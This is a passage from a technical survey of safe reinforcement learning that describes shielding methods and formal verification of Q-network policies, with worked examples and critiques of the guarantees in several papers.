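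Only 72 of the 301 combinations of agent and property passed in all 30 runs. Every agent violated the same 24 of the 43 properties, and only 4 properties were satisfied by every agent. An agent must satisfy three of those four to reach even a tenth of the human score, so training for reward had enforced them indirectly. In most of the other cases, the agent failed either in all 30 runs or in none.

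Agents with higher rewards also tended to be safer, with a correlation of 0.69, but all seven let the gun in *Assault* overheat, which an agent can prevent by not firing when the heat bar is nearly full. Overheating is penalised no more than any other way of losing a life, and the agents evidently gained enough from firing to make up for it. The total of 24 is less alarming given that it depends on which properties the researchers chose, a choice they describe as highly subjective. The agents tested are also now several generations old.

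### Simulating a few steps ahead

To repair these agents, Giacobbe and colleagues used a bounded-prescience shield, which tries out future actions in the emulator before the agent acts. Let $A_H(s)$ be the set of actions that begin at least one sequence of H steps without a violation. The shield then selects

$$a=\underset{a\in A_H(s)}{\arg\max}\;Q(s,a;\theta).$$

The shield selects the network's highest-ranked action that has a safe continuation. If no action has one, it keeps the network's original choice. The network needs no further training.

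The search first simulates the actions the network would choose. If the next H steps are safe, the shield approves the network's action after this single short simulation. If they lead to a violation, the search backtracks and tries other actions. It also stores unsafe sequences so that it does not have to test them again at the next step.

The search is slow when safe sequences are rare. Atari games have up to 18 actions, so there are up to 18⁵ (about 1.9 million) sequences of five steps and 18¹⁰ (about 3.6 trillion) of ten. An emulator simulating a million steps per second would need about two seconds to try every sequence for H = 5, and about six weeks for H = 10. This worst case occurs when the agent has reached a state from which every sequence fails.

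With H = 5, the shield made the DQN and IQN agents satisfy all the shallow properties, whose violations result from actions in the last ten frames. A horizon of three steps was already enough for the properties the researchers considered simple. But for 26 of the 43 properties, DQN had no safe runs out of 30, with or without the shield. The same was true of 21 properties for IQN. The shield worked well when a violation was easy to avoid at the last moment, or when the agent already avoided it in most runs.

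One rule in *Bowling* forbids missing all the pins. The throw that causes a miss happens hundreds of frames before the ball passes the pins. A shield that checks five steps ahead detects the miss only when the ball is already rolling in the wrong direction, and no computer could try all sequences of several hundred steps.

The shielded agents earned only slightly more reward on average. Giacobbe and colleagues see this as one reason ordinary training does not remove the violations.

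### When the danger lies beyond the horizon

A bounded shield can let a robot enter a state from which no action can save it, as a one-step filter could in the five-cell example. Suppose a trolley moves one metre per step and needs eight metres to stop. A shield that checks five steps ahead cannot detect a wall more than five metres away. Once the wall is within range, braking can delay the collision but not prevent it. When every five-step sequence of actions ends in a collision, the bounded-prescience shield has no safe action to choose and returns control to the network.

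A longer horizon solves the problem only if it covers the interval between the last chance to avoid a violation and the violation. For the shallow Atari properties, this interval is at most ten frames by definition, so H = 10 is always enough, with the overhead calculated above. In most environments, the designer does not know how long this interval is. Könighofer and colleagues recommend a horizon longer than the distance between neighbouring decisions, but this is a rule of thumb.

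Model predictive shielding, a method by Li and Bastani that Könighofer and colleagues describe, instead checks whether a backup policy could bring the robot, after the proposed action, to a state where it can remain safe forever within k steps. For the trolley, the backup policy is to brake, and the safe state is standing still. The trolley carries out the proposed action if it passes this test. Otherwise it brakes, which is safe because the previous action passed the same test.

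If the predictions are correct, this restores a guarantee for every later step, and the program simulates one policy instead of millions of sequences. However, the method rejects any action after which the backup policy would fail, even if some other manoeuvre would succeed. With k = 5, the trolley could never go too fast to stop within five steps. Könighofer and colleagues also object that the method replaces a rejected action with one specific action, while an ordinary shield lets the learner choose among all safe actions. A 2024 method cited by Pranger and Könighofer replaces the fixed backup policy with a planner that also tries to make progress on the task.

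All these methods need a way to predict the next states. An emulator predicts them perfectly, but a robot in a real building would have to rely on a hand-built simulator or a learned model.

### Rules written by hand

A designer can avoid both the model and the search by writing down which actions are unsafe. Politowicz, Mazumder and Liu (2024), in *Safety Through Permissibility*, combine such rules with rules against actions that are merely useless. They call an action "permissible" unless it is known to rule out the best result. The shield checks the network's choice against the list of forbidden actions and replaces the choice if it is listed, which takes almost no time.

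One of their tests was CartPole, a standard task in which a cart must balance an upright pole by moving left or right. An attempt fails if the pole tilts by 12 degrees or the cart moves too far from the centre. Once the pole has tilted by more than 3 degrees and is still falling, their rule forbids pushing the cart in the direction opposite to the fall. Under the simulator's usual sign convention, however, the paper's formula appears to forbid pushing the cart in the same direction as the fall. Without a model, no program can check a handwritten rule for mistakes like this.

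With the shield, the learner solved CartPole within 200 episodes, while double DQN, a variant of DQN, had not solved it after 500. In *FlappyBird*, where a bird must fly through gaps between pipes, the shielded learner needed 1,550 episodes instead of 1,750, saving more than 20 hours. A look-ahead shield based on Giacobbe and colleagues' shield learned *FlappyBird* faster at first but ended with a lower score. A precomputed shield failed to solve the game. The comparison is not entirely fair to the precomputed shield, which credited rewards to the network's rejected choice instead of the action the shield carried out.

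The theoretical argument covers only deterministic environments. It assumes that every unsafe action immediately earns the lowest possible reward and ends the episode. The best policy never takes such an action, so forbidding it does not lower the best achievable total reward. The CartPole rule does not meet this assumption, since a wrong push at 3 degrees does not end the episode and still earns the full reward.

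Politowicz and colleagues also state that shields can guarantee safety for only a single step, which is true of their shield but not of the absolute shields described earlier. Their CartPole rule mentions only the pole, so the cart can run off the end of its track even if the rule is met at every step.

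## Shields learned from experience

Every shield described so far relies on a model, a simulator or a list of rules that somebody supplied. Without one, a program has to learn from data which actions are dangerous, and such data are scarce because the robot is supposed to avoid danger. The robot in the row of five cells, for example, could discover the ice only by sliding into the pit. A shield that allows untried actions lets the robot fall at least once, while one that blocks them all prevents the fall but also blocks harmless actions, so it never collects evidence that they are safe.

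### Intervals instead of exact probabilities

Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, collect the dangerous experience in a simulator before training begins. Their program tries every action in every state many times and uses the results to compute an interval for each transition probability. The shield then assumes the worst probabilities within these intervals.

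Suppose a shortcut crashes with a true probability of 0.1. If 10 of 100 tries end in a crash, the 95 per cent interval runs from about 0.05 to 0.18. With 100 crashes in 1,000 tries, it runs from about 0.08 to 0.12. If the designer allows a risk of 0.15, the shield wrongly blocks the shortcut after 100 tries but allows it after 1,000. If the allowed risk were 0.08, a shield that used only the observed crash rate would wrongly allow the shortcut after about a third of 100-try samples, because their crash rate would be 0.08 or lower.

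The shield uses the risk budgets described earlier, except that the average budget of the next states must stay within the current budget q even under the worst probabilities:

$$\max_{P\in\mathcal{P}(s,a)}\sum_{s'}P(s')\,q(s')\le q,\qquad q(s')\ge\beta(s').$$

Here 𝒫(s, a) is the set of probability distributions that fit the intervals. β(s′) is an upper bound on the risk from s′ if the robot acts as safely as possible and the probabilities are as bad as the intervals allow.

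Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that if the true probabilities lie within the intervals, every policy that obeys these conditions keeps the risk within the limit, both during and after training under the shield. The specification must be a safety property, the model used for the shield must be finite, and β must not exceed the limit in the starting state. Because the intervals hold only with a certain confidence, so does the bound on risk. For example, one might be 95 per cent confident that the risk of a violation per run is at most 5 per cent.

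All the intervals must be correct at once. A grid with 225 cells and five actions has 253,125 conceivable transitions, so each interval may fail with a probability of only about 2 in 10 million. This requirement widens the intervals only moderately. If an outcome has not occurred in 1,000 tries, the upper limit on its probability is about 1.6 per cent, compared with 0.4 per cent for a single interval at 95 per cent confidence.

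### What the designer must know, and what the shield costs

That upper limit stays above zero no matter how many tries are made. The designer must therefore specify which transitions are possible or supply a lower bound on the nonzero probabilities. This is the same kind of knowledge that restores PAC guarantees for LTL.

A second theorem shows that, as the intervals shrink, the best return under the shield approaches the best return of any safe policy. This requires β to be strictly below the limit in the starting state. If the shield uses a simplified model, the history of simplified states and actions must also determine the full history. A Pac-Man shield that ignores coins meets this condition because the player's path determines which coins remain. One of the media-streaming tasks in the experiments does not meet it because the shield ignores a buffer whose level changes at random, so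 only the safety theorem covers that task.

The bound on the lost reward is loose. Suppose γ = 0.99, rewards lie between −1 and 1, and some policy beats the safety limit by 5 percentage points even in the worst case. Returns then range from −100 to 100. To guarantee a loss of at most 10, the program would have to estimate the transition probabilities to within about 5 in a million. For a probability near 0.1, this would take more than ten billion tries of each action.

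The experiments needed far fewer samples. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues used PPO on two versions each of a media-streaming task, a grid with bombs, and Pac-Man, with between 10 and 20,000 samples per state-action pair. The upper end is 22.5 million simulated moves for the 225-cell grid. With too few samples, the program sometimes could not build a shield, because even the safest policy might exceed the risk limit in the worst case. With somewhat more, the shielded agent was safe but earned little. Its return then rose with the number of samples until it was close to the return with exact probabilities. An agent with a shield based on observed frequencies often earned more at first, but it frequently exceeded the risk limit at small and moderate sample sizes.

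The evidence for safety comes mainly from the proof, because these results are curves without violation counts and each evaluation used only 15 episodes. One task allowed a risk of 1 per cent, but a policy with a 2 per cent risk would still complete 15 episodes without a violation about three times in four.

PPO chooses a mixture of two actions here, which a DQN cannot do. However, the implementation passes the same unused risk budget to every next state, so a DQN could use the simpler budget mask from the section on probabilistic shields, with β in place of the exact minimal risk.

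### A learned estimate of the remaining risk

*ProSh*, by Hamel-De le Court and colleagues, does not require a simulator or known transitions. It replaces β with the output of a neural network, the backup critic, which estimates the lowest cost the agent can achieve after each action. A backup policy chooses the action with the lowest estimate.

If the agent proposes an action that exceeds its budget, the shield chooses randomly between that action and the backup action. Suppose the budget is 0.2, the proposed action needs 0.5 and the backup action needs 0.1. If we ignore discounting, the shield lets the agent take the proposed action with probability 0.25 and the backup action with probability 0.75, which brings the average down to 0.2.

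Let Δ be the critic's largest error over all states and actions, and $\gamma_c$ the discount factor for costs. If the initial budget is at least the critic's lowest estimate for the starting state, then the expected discounted cost of a shielded policy is at most

$$\text{initial budget}+\frac{2\Delta}{1-\gamma_c}.$$

This theorem also holds in random environments. But with Δ = 0.01 and $\gamma_c$ = 0.99, the second term is 2. If a violation costs 1 and ends the run, the total cost can never exceed 1, so the bound is uninformative. To reduce the term to 0.01, the critic would have to be accurate to within 0.00005 everywhere, including in states the robot has never visited. Discounting also gives late violations less weight, so one after 100 steps counts as only 0.37.

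The bound is weakest at the start of training, when the critic is least accurate. The paper lists settings in which Δ approaches zero, such as tabular Q-learning with sufficient exploration, but that exploration includes trying the dangerous actions. A designer can start with a smaller budget to leave a margin for the critic's error, but must know roughly how large the error is.

The optimality theorem applies only to deterministic environments, where the best shielded policy approaches the best safe policy as Δ approaches zero. In a random environment, giving every next state the same remaining risk budget can rule out the best policy, as in the earlier example with two rooms. The paper suggests learning how to divide the budget, but leaves this to future work.

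The implementation uses TD3, an off-policy actor-critic method for continuous actions that trains two value networks and normally uses the lower estimate. This helps avoid overestimating rewards, but it understates the danger when the networks estimate costs. The backup critic's target therefore combines the lower estimate with the average of the two. In some training episodes, the backup policy takes over partway through, which gives the critic data about what happens when the robot acts to stay safe.

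Hamel-De le Court and colleagues tested *ProSh* on six simulated robot tasks, with three training runs each, and report the results as curves. In the two tasks with a speed limit, the average cost stayed below its limit of 10 throughout training. In the two tasks that required driving in circles, it stayed below the limit after a short initial period. In the two tasks with a goal and hazards, the average cost was below its limit of 5, but the variation between runs extended above it. *ProSh* earned less reward in these last two tasks than CPO and FOCOPS, which were less safe. A limit on average cost permits some violations, so these results do not show that the robot obeyed a rule such as "never enter the hazard".

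### A recovery policy

*RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) trains one policy to earn reward and a second, the recovery policy, only to avoid violations. Before each step, the shield estimates the risk of taking the proposed action and then following the recovery policy. If the risk is below a threshold, the shield allows the action. Otherwise, the recovery policy chooses the action.

In the tabular version, Q-learning trains both policies on the product of the environment and a safety automaton. Rejected actions receive a value of zero so that inflated estimates do not lead the learner to keep proposing them. This works if rewards are never negative; otherwise, a value of zero would make a forbidden action look better than a safe one.

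RECREG has three modes. The exact mode computes risks from known transition probabilities. The model-based mode uses observed frequencies, and the model-free mode trains another set of Q-values to predict the probability of a violation within a fixed number of steps.

Goodall and Belardinelli's central theorem is that the shielded policy keeps a run's total risk within a limit if the recovery policy's risk from the start is below the limit and the thresholds for all steps add up to no more than the limit. These conditions are not sufficient, because the thresholds leave out the risk that the recovery policy takes.

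Suppose the limit is 0.1 over ten steps, with a threshold of 0.01 per step. At the first step, every action crashes with probability 0.09. At each later step, the robot can choose a safe action or one that crashes with probability 0.009. The recovery policy has a total risk of 0.09, so both conditions hold. The shield allows the risky action at all nine later steps, and a robot that always takes it crashes with probability 1 − 0.91 × 0.991⁹, or about 0.16. The conclusion does follow if the recovery policy's initial risk and all the thresholds add up to at most the limit. It therefore holds when the recovery policy starts with no risk.

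The learned modes also require that any action that is too risky be identifiable as such within a known number of steps. The model-based theorem further requires a minimum number of visits to every state-action pair. For a grid with 225 cells and five actions, a look-ahead of ten steps and a permitted error of 0.01, the formula in the proof gives more than 300 million visits per pair at 95 per cent confidence. The proof adds up the chance of an error at every step, so if this chance is 1 per cent per step, the guaranteed confidence falls to zero after 100 steps.

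For all three modes, Goodall and Belardinelli prove that the Q-values converge to the best policy that the correct shield would permit. For the learned modes, the proof requires infinitely many visits to every state-action pair, but a working shield stops the robot from visiting the dangerous ones. If exploration bypasses the shield, the robot can exceed its risk limit during training. The recovery policy's risk estimates also start at zero in the proof, so every action looks safe at first. The theorem therefore guarantees safety in these modes only after the estimates are correct.

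### How well the tabular version kept its limits

Goodall and Belardinelli compared the learned modes with several other methods on nine tasks. Each pair of numbers in the table gives the percentage of episodes without a violation and the return, averaged over the last 100 training episodes of ten runs.

| Task and required safety | Q-learning without a shield | RECREG, model-free | RECREG, model-based |
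|---|---|---|---|
| Media streaming, 96% | 0 / −0.02 | 96.1 / −21.7 | 98.5 / −22.9 |
| Bridge crossing, 95% | 36.8 / 0.30 | 99.8 / 1.00 | 99.8 / 1.00 |
| Coloured grid, first rule, 99% | 0 / 32.7 | 98.0 / 21.4 | 98.6 / 18.5 |
| Coloured grid, third rule, 99% | 0 / 32.7 | 97.9 / 26.5 | 99.6 / 23.2 |
| Small Pac-Man, 99% | 39.6 / 0.99 | 89.4 / 0.91 | 98.4 / 0.06 |

Both modes met all four targets of 95 or 96 per cent, but each missed four of the five targets of 99 per cent. Some of these shortfalls are within measurement error. The model-free mode's shortfall in Pac-Man is not, because it broke the rule in 10.6 per cent of episodes, more than ten times the limit. The model-based mode was much safer in Pac-Man but earned almost no reward.

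The exact mode avoided violations in 99.7 per cent of Pac-Man episodes and had a return of 0.995, so the shield's poor results there without a model come from having to learn the risks. The exact mode also had a higher return than an earlier shield with risk budgets and exact probabilities in all four tasks where Goodall and Belardinelli compared them. The model-free version, however, had no clear advantage in Pac-Man. TRPO-Lag, which adjusts a penalty for violations during training, was as safe and had a higher return (0.98).

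### World models and earlier approximate shields

An agent that sees only images cannot keep a table of risks, so the deep version of RECREG uses DreamerV3, a reinforcement learning method. DreamerV3 trains a neural network, called a world model, to predict future observations and rewards in compressed form. Before each action, the shield simulates 512 possible futures in the world model and counts how many lead to a violation.

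The approach goes back to *Approximate Shielding of Atari Agents for Safe Exploration* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2023). Goodall and Belardinelli used the safety labels that Giacobbe and colleagues had written for Atari games, but replaced the emulator with a learned world model, DreamerV2. The model's prediction errors grow in longer simulations, so they kept the simulations short and added a safety critic, which estimates the cost of what happens afterwards. For example, if a robot steps onto a conveyor belt that ends in acid, a two-step look-ahead may not reach the acid, but a trained critic can assign a high cost to the belt itself.

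They also calculate how many simulated runs the shield needs. To estimate a risk to within e, with a failure probability of at most δ, the number of runs m must satisfy

$$m\ge\frac{1}{2e^2}\ln\frac{2}{\delta}.$$

For e = δ = 0.05, the formula gives 738 runs. For e = δ = 0.01, the values listed for deep RECREG, it gives about 26,500. This is far more than the 512 runs the shield uses, although the formula overestimates the number needed when the risk is small. More runs would reduce only the sampling error. The formula holds only if the simulations follow the true dynamics, and the 2023 paper leaves errors in the world model to future work. In preliminary tests on a small set of Atari games, the shield reduced the rate of violations and sometimes sped up learning.

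Deep RECREG allows a risk of 0.01 at every step. A game of *Seaquest*, in which a submarine rescues divers, can last 27,000 steps. The allowed risks could then add up to 270, so the theorem about total risk does not apply. The table compares deep RECREG with DreamerV3 alone and with an approximate shield that the same researchers published in 2023. Each pair of numbers gives the return and the violation rate, averaged over five training runs.

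| Task | DreamerV3 without a shield | Approximate shield from 2023 | Deep RECREG |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Seaquest*: surface only with a diver, keep enough oxygen, avoid enemies | 2,440 / 0.00053 | 2,350 / 0.00042 | 3,140 / 0.00044 |
| *Seaquest*: surface within 30 steps of picking up a diver | 2,440 / 0.0018 | 2,480 / 0.0002 | 2,700 / 0.00025 |
| Simple robot, first hazard course | 22.2 / 0.056 | 16.7 / 0.004 | 17.3 / 0.005 |
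| Simple robot, second hazard course | 20.6 / 0.188 | 6.4 / 0.013 | 7.9 / 0.021 |
| Car, first hazard course | 17.4 / 0.084 | 7.3 / 0.006 | 7.6 / 0.004 |

The first *Seaquest* rule mostly describes good play, so a shield makes little difference to the violation rate. On the hazard courses, deep RECREG reduced the rate by 89 to 96 per cent, but the return also fell by 22 to 62 per cent. Goodall and Belardinelli describe the two shields as almost indistinguishable on these courses.

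The world model learns to recognise violations from examples in the replay buffer, which has none until the agent commits a violation. The model can then generalise to similar states, which a table cannot do. But if cell 4 looks like the dry cells around it, a network trained only on those cells will probably predict, wrongly, that the robot can stop there.

In 2022, Waga and colleagues proposed dynamic shielding, which learns a different kind of model, a finite automaton built from the runs observed so far. The method computes a shield from the automaton and updates both as training continues. The automaton merges different histories into one state when the observed runs don't distinguish them, so the shield can block an action after a history that the agent has never experienced. If the robot has fallen into the pit from cell 4 after coming straight from cell 1, the automaton may also predict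 a fall when the robot reaches cell 4 by a detour. The method needs no prior model, but merging two histories that should be separate can make the shield block a safe action or allow an unsafe one.

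## Checking a Q-network after training

Once training stops, a Q-network's greedy policy is fixed, which turns the product MDP into a Markov chain. If x stands for a pair of environment state and automaton state, the chain's transition probabilities are

$$P_\theta(x,x')=P^{\otimes}\big(x,\ \arg\max_a Q(x,a;\theta),\ x'\big).$$

The satisfaction probability of this chain applies only to the greedy policy. A robot that still takes a random action one time in ten follows a different chain, which has to be checked separately.

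### Building the chain one query at a time

*COOL-MC* (Gross, Jansen and colleagues, 2022) presents a tool that connects reinforcement learning, including deep Q-learning, to the probabilistic model checker Storm. The user supplies a formal model of the environment. The tool starts in the initial state, queries the network for an action, adds every state that action could lead to, and repeats this for each new state. It never expands actions the network does not select. When no new states appear, Storm computes the requested probability.

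Suppose the network for the four-room building sends the robot through the east door in (A, waiting) and back through the same door in (charger, charged). The chain then contains only these two of the seven pairs that can occur. It keeps returning to the accepting pair, so the satisfaction probability is one. The network might rank the door to the hazard highest in room B, but a robot that starts in A never enters B. The result doesn't apply if the robot starts in B.

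The table shows how large the chains became on a laptop with 8 GB of memory.

| Task | States in the MDP | States in the chain | Transitions in the chain | Time to build |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen Lake | 17 | 14 | 34 | 0.25 s |
| Taxi | 8,576 | 252 | 507 | 5 s |
| Collision avoidance, 10 × 10 | 1,077,628 | 1,000,000 | 29 million | 52 min |
| Collision avoidance, 11 × 11 | 1,885,813 | 1,771,561 | 52 million | 65 min |
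| Collision avoidance, 12 × 12 | 3,148,444 | 2,985,984 | 89 million | 110 min, then the check failed |

In the taxi task, fixing the policy removed 97 per cent of the states. In collision avoidance, it removed almost none. The Markov chain for the 10 × 10 grid has exactly 100³ states, one for every placement of the agent and two obstacles. But fixing the policy removed three quarters of the transitions, which was enough to fit into memory a problem that Storm could not handle as an MDP. Building the chain took more than 90 per cent of the total time.

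The 10 × 10 network had an expected time to collision of 471 steps. A finite expected time means a collision is certain to happen eventually, so this network satisfies G ¬collision with probability zero.

The results are exact, up to small numerical errors, but only for the model. COOL-MC assumes no formal relation between the training environment and the model it checks, so the user must make sure that they match. If the robot will have only a rough fuel gauge, the tool can group fuel levels and allow every action that the network would choose at any level in the group. This turns the chain back into an MDP, for which Storm computes a best and a worst case.

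*Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* (2021) uses a similar idea for continuous states. It divides the state space into cells and uses a network verification tool to find every action the network could output somewhere in each cell. The check then assumes that any of these actions could occur anywhere in the cell, so it may fail even when the controller is safe. Using smaller cells might remove these false alarms.

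### When an exact check fails

A good network can still have a low probability of success. In Frozen Lake, an agent crosses slippery ice to reach a frisbee and moves as intended only a third of the time. After 100,000 training episodes, the network still had an 18 per cent chance of ending up in the water. Solving the equations for the standard map shows that the best possible chance of reaching the frisbee is 14/17, or about 82 per cent, so more training could not improve the result. The agent could avoid the water entirely by always choosing "up", but it would then stay on the top row and never reach the frisbee.

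If the full MDP fits in memory, Storm can compute the best probability any policy could achieve. When the network falls well short of it, the designer can retrain the network, override its action in a few states, or add a shield built from the same model. Each of these changes the policy, so the tool must build a new chain. The new chain is needed even for a shield that blocks every route to the hazard, because the shield's corrections might stop the robot from ever reaching the charger.

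*Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* (Gross, 2026) automates the repair. A large language model writes the weights of a small policy network without Q-learning or gradient descent. If the check fails, the language model receives the computed probability, a sample of states with the network's actions, and the best earlier network if it did better. The language model then edits the weights, and the process repeats until the requirement holds or a round limit is reached.

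Two language models produced 18 networks for three environments. All 18 achieved the best possible probability before any feedback from the model checker, so they provide no evidence about whether feedback can repair a network. Feedback mattered in one of six further runs with a fuel-reserve rule. In that run, an earlier step had raised the network's agreement with a set of optimal actions to 98.4 per cent but caused it to break the rule, and one round of feedback made it comply again.

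*Formally-Sharp DAgger for MCTS* (2023) explains why a network's agreement with an expert is a poor test of safety. In Frozen Lake, a network can copy the expert in every state except one, where it walks into a hole. Its accuracy is then nearly perfect, but if most runs pass through that state, most runs can fail.

### A certificate computed during tabular learning

Hasanbeig and colleagues compute a probability while a tabular learner is still training, without a model supplied in advance. Their program counts how often each action leads to each next state and uses the frequencies as estimated probabilities P̂. Each pair x starts with a value C(x) of 0 if the automaton can no longer accept, and 1 otherwise. After each step, the program updates the pair that the robot has just left:

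$$C(x)\leftarrow\max_a\sum_{x'}\hat P(x,a,x')\,C(x').$$

The final values matched those that the model checker PRISM computed from the known model, on a nine-cell grid and a 1,600-cell grid.

C takes a maximum, so it estimates what the best policy could achieve, which may be far more than the current policy achieves. A high value therefore does not show that training has finished, though a low final value suggests that the task is too hard. C does not certify a Q-network, because it relies on a table and becomes exact only in the limit.

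The printed update can also settle on a wrong value. Suppose the robot takes gamble B, the one-way door, and ends up in the room without a charger. The automaton stays in "waiting", from which it could still accept if a charger appeared, so C starts at 1 in this room and every update leaves it at 1. The gamble receives a certificate of 1, although its satisfaction probability is 0.5. Hasanbeig and colleagues rely on the equation having only one solution, but without discounting it can have more than one. A correct version would have to detect sets of states that the robot can't leave and that contain no accepting state, and set C to 0 there.

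### Counting violations in simulated runs

If the chain is too large to build, the designer can run the policy many times and count violations. *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (2023) describes deep statistical model checking, a method by Gros and colleagues in which the network chooses the actions in a simulated formal model. The method treats the network as a black box, so it works with any architecture. *How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems?* (2021) describes a test on a driving task in which the car had to reach a goal quickly without hitting a wall.

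Suppose 300 independent runs contain no violation. If the true probability of a violation is p, this happens with probability $(1-p)^{300}$, which drops below 5 per cent once p exceeds 0.00994. The designer can therefore be 95 per cent confident that p is below about 1 per cent. A single violation among the 300 runs would raise this upper limit to about 1.6 per cent. Showing that p is below 0.1 per cent takes about 3,000 runs without a violation.

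Estimating an arbitrary probability takes more runs. Hoeffding's inequality gives 18,445 runs for an error of at most 0.01 at 95 per cent confidence, and about 1.8 million for an error of at most 0.001. These numbers do not depend on how many states the environment has. The 30 runs per Atari agent in the earlier safety analysis were enough only because each starting point had exactly one possible run.

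After a failed test, the designer can use the recorded violations to see where the policy goes wrong, and add them to the replay buffer for further training. The review reports that researchers have used deep statistical model checking to improve learned policies. But repeated testing weakens the evidence, a problem that exact checks do not have. A network with a 1 per cent risk passes a test of 300 runs about one time in 20. If a designer retrains and retests 20 times, and every version has this risk, the probability that at least one version passes is 63 per cent. To keep the overall chance of such an error below 5 per cent, each of the 20 tests would need 597 runs without a violation.

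### Why finite runs are not enough for "forever"

A simulation has to stop. Suppose a robot has a one-in-a-million chance of entering the hazard at every step. There is a 74 per cent chance that 300 runs of 1,000 steps contain no violation, yet the robot will eventually enter the hazard with probability one. The test bounds the risk over only the first 1,000 steps. For a liveness property such as G F charger, a finite run cannot count as a success or a failure.

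A simulator can avoid this problem if it can recognise that the run has entered a set of states it will never leave. The run then satisfies the formula if the set contains an accepting state and violates it otherwise. Recognising such a set from samples requires extra knowledge, such as the lower bound on nonzero transition probabilities that restores PAC guarantees for LTL. Hasanbeig and colleagues note that statistical methods work well for finite-horizon formulas, but those for unbounded properties cover only a few kinds of specification.

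### Distilling the network into a small model

Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez (2021), in *Distillation of RL Policies with Formal Guarantees via Variational Abstraction*, address unknown environments with continuous states. They run the trained policy and use the recorded steps to train a variational autoencoder, a neural network that compresses its input into a short code and reconstructs the input from it. Here the codes are binary, so there are finitely many. The method also learns the transition probabilities between codes and trains a new policy to imitate the original by choosing actions from the codes. A model checker can then analyse the small model formed by the codes and their transition probabilities.

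The guarantee applies to the new policy, so the robot must use that policy instead of the original network. The method works with a policy from any reinforcement learning algorithm. A DQN already has a finite list of actions, so the autoencoder only has to compress the states.

Let $Q^{\varphi}(s,a)$ be the discounted value of reaching a target in the real environment, possibly while avoiding a hazard, and $\bar Q^{\varphi}$ the corresponding value in the small model. If φ(s) is the code for state s, then

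$$\mathbb{E}\,\big|Q^{\varphi}(s,a)-\bar Q^{\varphi}(\phi(s),a)\big|\le\frac{\gamma L}{1-\gamma}.$$

L measures how far the model's predicted distribution of the next code is from the real one, from 0 for a perfect match to 1 for no overlap. Both sides average over the states the new policy visits and the actions it takes in the long run. The proof assumes that the environment is ergodic, which roughly means that every policy can reach every state again and settles into one long-run pattern. Environments that restart after each episode satisfy this assumption. The codes must also preserve the labels, which the method ensures by storing the labels in the codes.

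With γ = 0.99, the bound is 99 times L. An L of 0.01 gives a bound of 0.99, which barely constrains a value between 0 and 1. A bound of 0.01 requires an L of about 0.0001. A smaller γ tightens the bound, but the discounted value is then further from the probability of reaching the target. Like the averaged error bound for DQN, this bound can also be small even when errors next to a hazard are large.

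Measuring L directly would require many samples of what follows the same state and action, which a robot in a continuous environment can't collect. Delgrange and colleagues therefore estimate an upper bound on L. This bound is the average of one minus the probability that the model assigned to the next code observed. They prove that the estimate is within ε of the bound's true value with probability at least 1 − δ after ln(4/δ)/(2ε²) steps, or about 22,000 steps for ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05. Limiting the error in the final bound to 0.01 at γ = 0.99 would take about 215 million steps. The formula comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which normally requires independent samples, but consecutive steps of a run depend on each other.

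The upper bound is loose in random environments, even when the model is perfect. A door in the four-room building works with probability 0.9, so a perfect model assigns probability 0.9 to the door working and 0.1 to it failing. For a robot that tries a door at every step, the estimate is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18, although L is zero. At γ = 0.99, the bound on the difference in values is then 17.8. These samples therefore give a useful bound only when the model's transitions are almost deterministic.

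Training can also fail if the autoencoder leaves most of its codes unused. In the pole-balancing task CartPole, a standard replay buffer resulted in only two codes being used. Delgrange and colleagues solved this by replaying transitions with rare codes more often. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) cites their 2023 follow-up, *Wasserstein Auto-encoded MDPs*, which is also meant for verifying distilled policies.

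If the bound is too large, the designer needs a better model, perhaps with more codes or more data. If the bound is small but the new policy violates the specification, the policy must change. The designer could compute a better policy or a shield from the small model, but the bound covers only what the current policy does. A changed policy would reach other states and take other actions, where the model may be wrong, so the designer would have to collect new data and measure L again.

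### Certificate functions for continuous spaces

A supermartingale certificate avoids listing states by using a function W that assigns each state a non-negative number. If W is at least 1 in the hazard and never increases on average anywhere else, the probability of ever entering the hazard is at most the value of W at the starting state. Proving that the robot reaches a target instead requires W to decrease on average by at least some fixed ε > 0 at every step before the target. Because W cannot become negative, the robot then reaches the target with probability one, and the average number of steps is at most the starting value of W divided by ε.

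Abate, Giacobbe and Roy (2024), in *Stochastic Omega-Regular Verification and Control with Supermartingales*, extended such certificates to all of LTL. They use a Streett automaton, which has pairs of state sets (A, B) and accepts a run if, for every pair, visiting A infinitely often implies visiting B infinitely often. For each pair, the certificate must satisfy

$$\mathbb{E}[W(x')]\le\begin{cases}W(x)-\varepsilon & \text{if } x \text{ is in } A \text{ but not in } B\\ W(x) & \text{if } x \text{ is in neither.}\end{cases}$$

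In B, W may increase. These conditions must hold throughout a set that contains the starting state and that the chain never leaves.

For G F charger, the set A contains every state and the set B contains only the charger. If the robot in the four-room building shuttles between room A and the charger, W = 10/9 in room A and W = 0 at the charger form a certificate with ε = 1. The door out of room A fails one time in ten, so the average next value of W is 1/10 × 10/9 = 1/9, which is 1 less than its value in room A. W may increase when the robot leaves the charger, so the proof covers infinitely many visits.

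Abate, Contro and colleagues (2026), in *Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates*, show that reinforcement learning could supply W. For G F charger, they give a reward of 1 for each step at the charger and set

$$W(x)=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}-V^\pi(x),$$

where $V^\pi$ is the discounted value of the policy being checked. This is a valid certificate if the policy keeps returning to the charger with probability one and the expected wait has an upper limit. The same reward makes a learner prefer gamble B to the reliable loop A, but here it only evaluates a policy that is already fixed. If that policy takes gamble B and loses, W stays constant in the room without a charger, so the check fails as it should.

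Abate and colleagues tested eight formulas on a slippery 20 × 20 grid, each with one policy that satisfied the formula with probability one and one that did not. All eight satisfying policies produced valid certificates and none of the others did, even though one of the others satisfied its formula with probability 0.83. They confirmed the probabilities with PRISM. They computed the value functions by solving equations with known transition probabilities, not by training a neural network, and leave learned functions in continuous spaces to future work. They state that no data-driven method yet produces certificates for general LTL, although neural certificates exist for narrower tasks such as reaching a target while avoiding a hazard.

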